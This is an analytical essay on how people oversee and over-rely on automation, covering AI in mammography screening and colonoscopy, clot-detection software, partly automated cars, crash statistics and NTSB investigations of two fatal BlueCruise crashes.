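CAD, the older mammography software, did better in reader studies than in clinics. The FDA first approved it in 1998, and Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, was paying for it by 2002. By 2008, American radiologists used it on 74% of mammograms, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*.

*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003) was one of the encouraging reader studies. Nineteen radiologists read 120 women's mammograms, all of which the original readers had passed as normal. Doctors had later found an interval cancer, one that comes to light between screenings, in 31 of the women. With CAD, the radiologists identified 42.1% of these cancers instead of 32.2%, but they also recalled 23.9% of the healthy women instead of 16.9%.

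CAD made an average of 2.8 marks per woman and marked something in 73 of the 89 healthy women. At that rate, a clinic that screened 1,000 women, five of them with cancer, would have to review about 2,800 marks. Even if CAD marked all five cancers, that would be more than 500 marks per cancer.

Fenton, Taplin and colleagues (2007), in *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, studied 429,345 mammograms from 43 American facilities. Seven started using computer-aided detection between 1998 and 2002. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and biopsies rose by about a fifth. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but this could have been due to chance. Radiologists found almost the same number of cancers, 4.15 per 1,000 mammograms before and 4.20 after. A 2011 study also found more recalls and no gain in sensitivity.

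Radiologists in those early years may have needed time to learn to use CAD. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) covers a later period, from 2003 to 2009. It compares about 496,000 mammograms read with CAD and 130,000 read without it, by 271 radiologists. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, and specificity was almost identical. Among the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD, sensitivity was lower with it. The women and clinics may have differed between the two sets of mammograms, so this doesn't prove that CAD made radiologists miss cancers, but it makes a large benefit very unlikely.

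A radiologist who has seen hundreds of false marks for each true one has good reason to give the marks little attention, and will then dismiss some true ones too. In the reader study, by contrast, a quarter of the women had cancer.

### The Swedish trial

Current software is much more accurate than earlier software. The best evidence on its use comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that tested using AI scores to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this method or to the usual reading by two radiologists without AI.

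*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) reports that radiologists could see the score in the worklist and on the screen, so they knew it while they read. The software's marks stayed hidden until the radiologists had read the images. The researchers also told them to recall the 1% of women with the highest scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The software therefore affected the number of readers, what they expected to find, where they looked again and, for the top 1%, what they did by default.

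In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), radiologists found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. The AI group had about the same number of false alarms and needed 44% fewer readings.

The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without after two years of follow-up, or about 82 and 93 cancers. The results are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. This meets the trial's goal of showing that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%, but it doesn't establish that AI prevents interval cancers.

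Gommers and colleagues also report a sensitivity of 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and a specificity of 98.5% in both groups. The rise in sensitivity is not straightforward to interpret because the groups had different cancer totals. Screening found 338 of about 420 cancers with AI and 262 of about 355 without, where the totals include interval cancers. Two random groups of the same size should have had roughly the same number of cancers, so the 65 or so extra cancers in the AI group are probably ones that ordinary readers would have found at a later screening, or that would never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues give some reassurance on the second possibility. Most of the extra invasive tumours were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and there was no increase in the least aggressive type of in situ cancer (cancer that has not grown into the surrounding tissue).

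These are good results for patients, but they don't show how well radiologists caught the software's errors. Suppose marks and high scores led radiologists to find 90 cancers they would otherwise have missed, while low scores led them to miss 14 they would otherwise have found. The AI group would then have 76 more detected cancers than the other group, which is the difference in the trial. The difference would also be 76 if the software had helped radiologists find 76 more cancers and caused no such omission errors.

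The researchers wanted the scores to influence the radiologists. Imaging Technology News (2025) quotes them as saying they gave radiologists this information "to introduce a beneficial bias". They hoped radiologists would recall fewer healthy women when cancer was unlikely and miss fewer tumours when it was likely.

This is a reasonable policy. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10. If 10,000 mammograms contain 50 such cancers, about 44 are among the 1,000 or so mammograms with a score of 10, or one in 23. The other six are among the remaining 9,000, or one in 1,500. A radiologist who is less suspicious of a mammogram with a low score is justified in deferring to the AI. But she may also be less likely to find one of those six cancers, and in MASAI no second radiologist would read the mammogram after her.

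### The German screening study

The German study PRAIM recorded more of what individual radiologists did. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and for each one they could choose between their usual viewer and one with AI made by Vara, a company that employed some of the researchers.

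The AI tagged the least suspicious examinations as "normal" in the worklist before anyone had read them. It gave no help with the most suspicious ones unless the radiologist judged the mammogram unsuspicious. An alert then marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. Eisemann and colleagues call this the safety net.

| | MASAI | PRAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened with and without AI | 53,043 and 52,872 | 260,739 and 201,079 |
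| How women came to be in the AI group | At random | At least one radiologist chose the AI viewer |
| Radiologists per mammogram with AI | One or two, depending on the score | Two |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, with and without AI | 6.4 and 5.0 | 6.7 and 5.7 (adjusted) |
| Recalls per 1,000 women, with and without AI | 20.9 and 19.4 | 37.4 and 38.3 (adjusted) |

PRAIM's conclusion that AI did not increase recalls depends on statistical adjustment. Before adjustment, the detection rate was 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without, and the recall rate was 44.5 per 1,000 with AI and 38.4 without. Radiologists did not choose the AI viewer at random, so Eisemann and colleagues had to correct for who was reading and how suspicious the AI rated each mammogram. The result held in several alternative analyses. More than half of the extra cancers were in situ, and the increase in invasive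 cancers could have been due to chance.

The safety net provides the most direct evidence on checking, because radiologists saw its alerts after giving their own answers. They accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts (48%), which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Some of those women might have been diagnosed anyway, since the other radiologist could also have flagged the mammogram. But 38% of the recalls prompted by an alert revealed a cancer, compared with 14.5% of all recalls in the AI group.

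Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and the published figures don't include how many of those women had cancer. With the same 48% acceptance rate, there would be about 220 cancers among the rejected alerts if radiologists had chosen which ones to accept at random, and none if they had chosen perfectly.

Examinations that the software tagged "normal" show whether radiologists catch cancers it misses. In the AI group, radiologists overrode this tag for 8,032 examinations and sent them to a panel for discussion. The panel recalled 1,905 of the women and found 20 cancers that the software had missed.

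Results from the control group suggest that radiologists might have caught more cancers without the tag. The software also assessed the control group's mammograms, but nobody saw its results. Radiologists in that group found 25 cancers among the 107,164 examinations that the software classified as normal. At the same rate, they would have found about 36 cancers among the AI group's 154,891 such examinations, instead of 20. This is consistent with the tag making radiologists less careful, as the missing marks seem to have done in Taib and colleagues' experiment.

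However, chance is a plausible explanation because the numbers are small, and the two groups of women may have differed. Radiologists also recalled a slightly larger share of these women in the AI group (1.2%) than in the control group (1.1%), so they were not simply accepting the tags without checking. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged mammograms, compared with 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. Eisemann and colleagues could not measure reading times without AI, so it is unclear whether the tag made radiologists faster or those mammograms were easier to read.

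### Who is right when they disagree

Hospital records show how often radiologists override AI, but rarely whether the radiologist or the AI was right. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied the use of software that detects lung clots at eight American sites, starting in 2019. The software agreed with the radiologist on 96.7% of scans. In 1.7% of scans only the software reported a clot, and in 1.6% only the radiologist did.

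On average, radiologists rejected fewer of the software's flags after its first year, but individuals differed widely. Some rejected half of the clots it flagged, while others accepted nearly all of them. The records also include how often each radiologist moved the cursor over the image that had triggered an alert. Radiologists who did this for about 8% of alerts agreed with 81% of the flagged clots, as did those who did it for about 45%. A third group, who did it for 26%, agreed with 91%. Radiologists who seldom look at the software's evidence can therefore have the same agreement rate as those who look at it often.

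Some patients had another scan within 30 days, though these scans may not settle who was right. When the radiologist had rejected a clot flagged by the software, both found a clot in 31% of the later scans and neither found one in 65%. When only the radiologist had found a clot, neither found one in 54% of the later scans.

These figures are much weaker evidence about accuracy than they appear to be. A clot can form or dissolve in a month, and a patient whose radiologist diagnoses one usually gets drugs to treat it. Even when the radiologist and the software both found a clot in the first scan, both found one again in only 36% of later scans. The percentages also imply that only about 26 of the 1,375 patients with a second scan had a rejected flag. Doctors presumably ordered the second scans because they were worried about the patient, so those 26 are unlikely to be typical.

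In breast screening, a panel often decides what to do when readers disagree. Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* describes a study of 54,991 women in which panels recalled 14.2% of the women flagged by radiologists and 4.6% of those flagged by AI. They recalled 57.2% of the women flagged by two radiologists. The lower rate for AI could reflect automation neglect, but AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports the researchers' caution that the signs on mammograms flagged by AI may be less obvious to a radiologist. Gaube and colleagues avoided this problem by giving doctors the same advice labelled as coming from either AI or a human, and found no detectable difference in accuracy.

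### Working without the software afterwards

Doctors who get used to AI may also become worse at working without it, as Bainbridge's account of fading manual skills predicts. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspected growths on the live video.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) uses records from four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. Its use then depended on the date, so doctors still did many examinations without it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they examined without it (145 of 648) in the three months after. The 19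 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

The patients may have changed as well as the doctors. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to examine people from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Budzyń and colleagues still found a fall in the detection rate after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they did not know the reason for the examination for 37% of patients. They also note that the fall was larger at centres that had started with high detection rates, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period.

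Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations with AI, lower than the 28.4% they had achieved before they had any AI. The Polish figures fit two explanations for this drop. Randomised trials generally find that AI increases detection, so the later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the trials exaggerated the benefit of AI, because the doctors in them had become worse at examining patients without it.

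If the doctors did get worse, they are more likely to have paid less attention on the days when the software was off than to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma. People with decades of experience are unlikely to forget that in three months, and attention can recover quickly, so "deskilling" may be the wrong word.

A Norwegian trial published in June supports this to some extent (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

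| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI was gone than before it arrived. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so any effect may have been stronger there and may wear off once doctors stop using it. For the experienced doctors, the Norwegian result is also compatible with a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors had another year or more of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

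### Errors and reasons that nobody records

The MASAI researchers could count interval cancers because they followed the women for two years, but most hospitals that buy imaging software have no comparable check on it. AuntMinnieEurope's *ECR*, a report from a 2026 radiology congress, quotes a speaker who thought radiologists might see discrepancies in 5% to 10% of reports, although not all of them matter. He said the published data would make AI in radiology seem "incredibly safe" because so few people publish these cases.

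Software can also perform differently in a new clinic. When researchers ran Google's mammography AI on 9,266 live cases at 12 British sites, without letting it affect patients, they had to reset its threshold, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. A radiologist who defers to software because of its published accuracy may therefore be relying on results that don't apply to her patients. She has better reason to defer if her own clinic measures how the software performs.

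None of these studies recorded why doctors agreed or disagreed with the software. In PRAIM, researchers could have asked radiologists why they accepted each alert and had colleagues check those reasons against the images. Following up the women whose alerts radiologists rejected would show how often they were right to reject them.

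## Partly automated cars on public roads

Ordinary driving leaves no equivalent of the hospital records that show what a doctor and a program each concluded about a scan, so researchers study how people supervise Level 2 cars by filming drivers for weeks. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published two such studies in 2024.

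### A month in a Volvo

For *Rinse and repeat* (2024), Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues lent 29 Boston-area commuters a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks each. Its Pilot Assist system steers and keeps a set distance from the car in front, but the driver must hold the wheel. Analysts reviewed about 139 hours of motorway video and noted when drivers were using a phone or the car's controls, eating, grooming or handling an object.

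Volvo dealers updated the cars' software twice during the study, so the researchers analysed three groups of drivers separately. The table shows the share of driving time each group spent on these other activities.

| Drivers | Driving manually, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Driving manually, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the updates (10) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
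| Between the updates (10) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| After both updates (9) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

At first, the 20 drivers who took part before the second update spent a smaller share of their time on other activities with Pilot Assist on than when driving manually, as if they were monitoring an unfamiliar system. Within two weeks, the share with Pilot Assist on had more than tripled. The nine later drivers spent about a third of their time on other activities from the start. The updates had made the steering cut out less often, but these nine also drove more on motorways, and their training had emphasised the system's benefits. The study can't show which of these differences mattered.

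Some of the percentages come from very little driving. The ten drivers between the updates used Pilot Assist for a total of 0.6 hours in the last two weeks, so their 24.7% amounts to about nine minutes. For the ten earliest drivers, the odds of distraction were an estimated 3.3 times as high with Pilot Assist, but the data were compatible with anything from a slight fall to an elevenfold rise.

IIHS had to correct an earlier study of those ten drivers because analysts had made errors in coding the video. After the correction, IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) reported a 17-fold increase in driving with both hands off the wheel. Reagan and colleagues' later analysis found a nine- to tenfold increase. Even at the end, these drivers had both hands off the wheel for only 6.2% of their time with Pilot Assist.

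### Satisfying the reminder

Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, lent a 2020 Tesla Model 3 to 14 people who had never used partial automation. At the time, Tesla's Autopilot monitored attention only through a sensor that measured turning force on the steering wheel. When the sensor detected none for a while, Autopilot showed a message and a flashing blue light. If the driver did nothing, it added tones, then slowed the car and disabled itself for the rest of the trip, which the researchers call a lockout. Drivers could stop the sequence by nudging the wheel or turning a small dial on it.

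In 12,161 miles on Autopilot, the drivers triggered 3,858 reminders, about one every three miles. All but 72 ended at the silent first stage.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Reminders that went further, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Average length of a first-stage reminder | 3.45 seconds | 3.08 seconds |
| Reminders that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |
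| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |

Drivers got better at stopping the reminders but did not watch the road more. In the seconds around first-stage reminders, the share of time they spent looking away from the road and the display was nine percentage points higher in week 4 than in week 1. The share they spent on activities unrelated to driving also rose by nine points. They also took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner after the reminder stopped. IIHS's president, David Harkey, said in *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (IIHS, 2024) that drivers had been trained to think that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds".

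The sensor was also a poor measure of attention. Where the video showed the driver's hands, about half of the first-stage reminders began while at least one hand was on the wheel but not turning it. The same was true of eight of the nine lockouts in which the hands were visible. Drivers also stopped 126 reminders by moving the wheel with a knee or another part of the body. A driver can nudge the wheel without noticing the traffic, much as Bainbridge's operators could write numbers in a log without noticing them. The reminders also drew drivers' eyes to the display, and the share of time they spent looking at the road fell from 77% before a reminder to 56% during it.

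The researchers coded behaviour only around the reminders, so the study doesn't show how distracted these drivers were over a whole trip. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. The participants were getting used to a new car as well as to Autopilot, and a month is too short to show whether their habits had settled.

### How a reliable car teaches people not to watch

When a driver glances at her phone and the car stays in its lane, she learns that this stretch of road was safe to ignore. She is usually right, and each uneventful glance makes the next one easier. But a record without failures says much less about rare failures than it seems to. If something has not happened in *n* miles, the highest rate still compatible with that record, at 95% confidence, is about

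3 / n

Drivers in the Tesla study averaged 653 miles on Autopilot. A driver who saw no dangerous error in that distance could rule out only error rates higher than about one in 218 miles. A car that made a dangerous error every 1,000 miles would be far worse than an ordinary driver, but she would probably see no such error in a month. Her own experience therefore can't justify deferring to the car, even if the record feels long and convincing.

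The driver gets feedback from the reminders much more often than from serious mistakes by the car. She might need to intervene to prevent a crash once in several months, but she has to respond to a reminder every few miles, and a nudge of the wheel clears it immediately. If she looks away, she may also miss small mistakes that have no consequences, so the car's record could look better to her the less she watches it.

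This explanation fits the Volvo drivers who grew more distracted over the month, but not the nine who were distracted from the start. Those nine may have already trusted the system or learned to trust it within a few trips.

In 2022, IIHS surveyed regular users of Tesla's Autopilot, General Motors' Super Cruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Users often treated their cars as fully self-driving and said they were more likely to eat or text with the system on, according to Reuters' *Many U.S. drivers treat partially automated cars as self-driving*. According to Mueller and colleagues, the survey also found that drivers thought such activities were safer with the system on than when driving manually. Users found reminders only mildly annoying but strongly disliked lockouts, which fits the Tesla drivers' habit of letting reminders start and stopping them before they escalated.

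Neither method shows whether a driver picked up her phone because she thought it was safe or rationalised it afterwards.

### When drivers step in

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, November 2026) covers 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models. The recordings came from openpilot, software that can either drive a car or just log what the car's factory system does. About two-thirds involved factory systems. Many drivers volunteered their recordings, so they may be more interested in the technology than most owners.

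In 60% of the takeovers, the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop at something like a red light. In most of these cases, the driver wanted the car to do something else, so they provide little evidence about whether the car had made a mistake. Another 38% of takeovers happened while the car was keeping its lane or following traffic.

The closest Wang and Zhou came to counting system errors was a review of 749 takeovers with small safety margins, abrupt movements or strong reactions from the driver. In 323 of these, the car was rapidly closing on a vehicle ahead. In 97 of those, the log omitted that vehicle, recorded it late or otherwise didn't match the video. These mismatches are not a count of system errors, because the log doesn't show what a factory system had detected internally. The proportion also can't be applied to takeovers in general, because the researchers had picked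 out unusually dangerous cases.

Some evidence suggests that drivers react to how the car is driving. Wang and Zhou used a measure called looming, the speed at which the car is closing on the vehicle ahead divided by the gap between them. They modelled how people brake after taking over, then calculated how much looming there would have been if a person had been driving for the previous second.

Suppose a car is closing at 10 metres per second on a vehicle 50 metres ahead. If the car doesn't brake, its looming (closing speed divided by distance) after one second is 10/40, or 0.25. If a human driver would have braked gently, at 0.4 m/s², looming would have been 9.6/40.2, or about 0.24. Each 0.01 of difference between the car's looming and the human driver's was associated with about 20% higher odds that the system would be switched off in the next quarter of a second.

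So drivers were more likely to step in when the car was braking less than a person would, but the measure only slightly improved the model's predictions. The model ranked a moment just before a takeover above another moment 76.5% of the time with the measure and 75.6% without it. Braking later than a person would is also not necessarily an error, since the car might have been about to brake hard enough.

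In 78.5% of the 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead, it came closer to a collision in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before, measured by the time left before impact at current speeds. This doesn't mean that taking over made things worse, because braking takes time to work. In 65.6% of takeovers with braking or steering, the driver acted before the system switched off, but typically by less than a tenth of a second. This is partly because pressing the brake switches many systems off. Unlike the takeover times from simulators, these figures don't show how long a driver took to notice a problem.

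The recordings can't show how well drivers judge the car. They leave out cases where a driver should have taken over but did not, and nobody knows which of the recorded takeovers were unnecessary.

### Insurance claims and crash rates

Even if drivers watch the road less, partial automation could prevent crashes by steering and keeping a safe distance better than they do. Researchers therefore compare it with automatic emergency braking, which acts only when a collision is close. Emergency braking is unusual in this field because the machine checks the human, rather than the other way around.

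Nissan Rogues with forward collision warning and emergency braking had 8% fewer insurance claims for damage to other people's property, and BMWs with these features had 13% fewer, according to the Highway Loss Data Institute, IIHS's partner organisation. Adding partial automation brought no detectable further reduction. An older analysis of the Tesla Model S found that adding Autopilot lowered claims for damage to the insured car but brought no other benefit, according to IIHS.

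Insurance claims include many minor bumps in places where nobody uses partial automation. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system*, instead studied police-reported crashes in 17 American states, limited to the kinds that partial automation might prevent. On motorways, warning and emergency braking alone were associated with 49% fewer rear-end crashes by Nissan Rogues. The table compares Rogues that also had partial automation with those that had only the relevant crash-avoidance features.

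| Crashes per mile with partial automation added | Motorways | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end crashes | 26% lower | 43% lower |
| Crashes after leaving the lane | 25% lower | 31% lower |

Cars with partial automation were in about a quarter fewer of these crashes on motorways, but something else about the cars or their owners probably explains much of the difference. The differences are at least as large on slow roads, where drivers seldom use the system and its lane centring works only behind another vehicle.

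Better headlights are one possible explanation for the difference in lane-departure crashes between Rogues with and without partial automation. On motorways, the difference was largest in the dark, and Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have better headlights (IIHS, 2024). Among BMWs, partial automation was associated with 11% fewer lane-departure crashes on motorways, but the result was compatible with anything from 32% fewer to 17% more.

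These results don't rule out a benefit, because Cicchino knew which cars had the system but not whether it was on. In an earlier trial she cites, Volvo drivers used Pilot Assist for 8% to 20% of their motorway miles on average. If a system halved crashes while it was on and drivers used it for 20% of their miles, the overall rate would fall by only about 10%. A change of that size in either direction could easily go undetected in her data. The cars were also early models, from 2013 to 2019.

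Crash records are a poor guide to what drivers were doing. Phone data showed phone use in the 30 seconds before 7% to 8% of crashes, but police reports recorded it in under 1% of the same crashes, according to IIHS's *Study shows police reports undercount cellphone use before crashes* (2026).

### Why crashes per mile mislead

Tesla publishes much more favourable figures for Full Self-Driving (Supervised). The numbers below come from Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026), except those in the last row, which come from The Next Web.

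| Who is driving | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| The average American driver | 660,000 |
| Tesla drivers, without active safety features | 855,000 |
| Tesla drivers, with active safety features | 2.2 million |
| Full Self-Driving, with a driver supervising | 5.3 million |

The headline eightfold difference is between the first and last rows. But people driving Teslas manually with features such as emergency braking do more than three times as well as the average driver, whose car is often older and may have none of these features. Tesla owners may also differ from other drivers in age, income or where they live. Comparing Teslas only with each other reduces the advantage to about 2.4 times.

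The figures for Teslas and for other cars may not cover the same kinds of crashes. Senator Markey's office (2026) objected in June that Tesla counted crashes of its own cars in which an airbag went off, but compared them with federal data on crashes after which a vehicle was towed, many of which were less severe. Tesla acknowledges that differences in data collection could skew the national average either way. It says the comparison between its own cars is the most direct, and calls the benefit "clear and undeniable".

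Road type distorts comparisons even between identical cars. Koopman's *New Tesla FSD safety data* gives Tesla's baseline as one major collision per 1.5 million miles on highways and one per 505,000 miles elsewhere. If two groups of drivers both matched these rates, but one drove 58% of its miles on highways and the other 35%, the first would go about 820,000 miles between major collisions and the second about 660,000, though neither drove more safely. This gap explains only a small part of Tesla's claimed advantage, but it multiplies with the effects of newer cars and different ways of counting collisions. Koopman also objects that "highway" can include rural state roads as well as much safer motorways.

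Tesla's *Article 39*, the company's evidence for European approval, separates collision rates by class of road. This makes the comparison with manual driving fairer, but drivers still choose when to use the system. If they switch it off in heavy rain or before a difficult junction, any collision there is counted in the rate for manual driving.

Tesla's newest European figures avoid some of these problems. Full Self-Driving had 5.2 times fewer collisions than manual driving over 65 million km in five countries between April and July 2026, according to EVwire's *Europe* (2026). According to zecar, the manual drivers were also in Teslas with active safety features on, in the same countries and over the same period. Full Self-Driving had no collisions in 41.9 million km on highways. By the rule above, its true rate there could still be as high as about one collision per 14 million km.

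Crashes involving partly automated cars are rising in the United States. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems in July, four of them fatal. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a pseudonymous blog critical of the company, reports that from January to September, crashes in which an airbag went off rose by 160% on highways, to 536, and by 186% elsewhere, to 414.

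Counts like these can rise simply because people use the system more. According to the blog, crashes grew faster than miles, but non-highway driving also rose from 36% to 42% of the total in a year. At the baseline rates above, that shift alone would raise the collision rate by about 7%. The figures don't support the claim in the blog's title that the system has become less safe than human drivers.

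A perfectly fair comparison would still measure the car and its driver together. Leaving aside collisions that other people cause, the rate is roughly

collisions per mile = e × (1 − k)

where *e* is how often the car makes an error that would lead to a collision and *k* is the share of those errors that the driver catches. If a car makes one such error every 10,000 miles, drivers must catch 99.8% of them to reach one collision per 5.3 million miles. If it makes one every 4 million miles, they need to catch only about 25%. Tesla's collision figures can't show which is closer to the truth, so they can't show whether its drivers are good supervisors.

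Nobody inside a driverless car is there to catch errors. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes that would merit a police report than human drivers in the same areas and years. To make the comparison fair, they read descriptions of individual crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 22% of the crashes reported for highly automated cars clearly or possibly met that standard.

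## Crash investigations, lawsuits and blame

Investigators of a single crash can find out much about what the driver was doing, which collision rates can't show. They can compare the driver's account with the car's records of its speed, its warnings and sometimes the driver's eyes. Courts use similar evidence to decide who was at fault, and the prospect of a lawsuit may influence how doctors respond to AI.

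### Two fatal crashes with BlueCruise

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates serious transport accidents in the United States. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes that killed three people in early 2024. Both involved a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that allows hands-free driving on certain motorways. A camera on the steering column tracked the driver's gaze, and the car warned the driver after five continuous seconds of looking away from the road.

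On 24 February, at 9:48 p.m., one of the cars was travelling at 75 mph on Interstate 10 in San Antonio when it hit a Honda stopped in the centre lane. The Honda's driver died. Neither the Ford nor its driver had braked or steered. The road was straight and lit, and at that speed the Honda was in clear view for about 12 seconds. A driver further ahead had avoided it by quickly changing lanes.

In the last five seconds before the crash, the Ford's driver looked at the central screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. After each look he glanced at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. A glance of 0.2 seconds was enough to restart the five-second timer, so the car gave no warning in those five seconds and its software rated him as attentive. It had warned him 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. The NTSB calculated that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

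He told police that BlueCruise was on and that he was following directions to a charging station. He said of the Honda, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." Two weeks later he told Ford that "he was definitely paying attention to the road", according to the company's notes. He also said that he might have glanced at the screen and did not recall any alerts. He later declined, through a lawyer, to speak to the investigators.

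The gaze data contradict his claim that he was paying attention, but they don't show that he was lying. He looked at the road three times in those five seconds, and he may have remembered looking but not how briefly. Ford's software also classed him as attentive, based on the same eye movements.

The second crash happened on 3 March, at 3:16 a.m., in a work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A car ahead of the Ford swerved around the stopped cars, lost control and hit the barriers. The Ford then hit the Elantra at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone and pushed it into the Prius. The drivers of the Prius and the Elantra both died. One was standing in the road and the other was getting out of his car.

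The Ford's software recorded that its driver had looked through the windscreen for all of the last five seconds before the impact, and it rated her as attentive with high confidence. But one photograph saved by the camera, taken two seconds before the impact, showed her holding a dark rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another person in the same position in the same model of car and asked him to look at a phone, and the software consistently classed him as looking at the road. The investigators never got access to the driver's phone, so they could say only that she was probably using it.

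The driver told police that the car was in "auto drive", that she was going no faster than 64 mph and that she did not know what had happened. She also said she had been drinking. The NTSB used a hospital test taken three and a half hours after the crash to estimate that her blood alcohol had been 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre when she crashed. Pennsylvania presumes that a driver is impaired at 0.08. A blood test also found THC, the main psychoactive chemical in cannabis.

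### The finding of overreliance

The NTSB concluded that both drivers were distracted because they relied too much on BlueCruise. It defines overreliance as using an automated system without properly monitoring it, or in situations for which it was not designed. Any driver who looks at a screen while BlueCruise is on, for whatever reason, meets the first part of that definition. The finding that overreliance caused the distraction therefore needs separate evidence, because people also look at navigation screens when driving manually.

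In the San Antonio crash, there is some evidence that the driver looked away because he was relying on BlueCruise to steer. His last three looks at the screen were each shorter than the two-second maximum that federal guidelines recommend, so they could have come from an ordinary driver following navigation directions. The two earlier warnings are stronger evidence, because each was triggered only after he had looked away continuously for at least five seconds, which few people would risk at 75 mph if nothing else were steering. He had also owned the car from new and driven it almost 12,000 miles, and he seemed to understand what BlueCruise could do.

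The evidence of overreliance is weaker for the Philadelphia crash. Investigators did not know whether the driver had much experience with BlueCruise, and they inferred overreliance from the way she seemed to be holding the phone and from one earlier warning. But she was drunk, and drunk drivers use phones and fail to notice stopped cars even without automation. The NTSB listed alcohol first among the causes of her failure to respond and named her speed as a contributing factor. At 45 mph, she would have had a clear view of the Elantra for up to 7.9 seconds instead of about 5, though the car that swerved may have blocked part of that view.

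Whatever made the drivers look away, they had little reason to think that the car would stop for them. Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control is designed not to slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford chose this because signs and bridges can register as stopped vehicles, and braking for them could cause crashes. In screening terms, Ford accepted lower sensitivity for higher specificity. The owner's manual warned that the system was not for avoiding crashes, but it did not mention this limit. A driver could cover thousands of miles without meeting a stationary car in his lane, and so not discover the limit.

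Automatic emergency braking is a separate system, and it did not activate in either crash. In Philadelphia the sensors registered the Elantra as a stationary vehicle only 0.4 seconds before impact, with the lowest level of confidence. Ford told investigators that it would not expect current systems of this type to brake for a stopped vehicle at night at such speeds.

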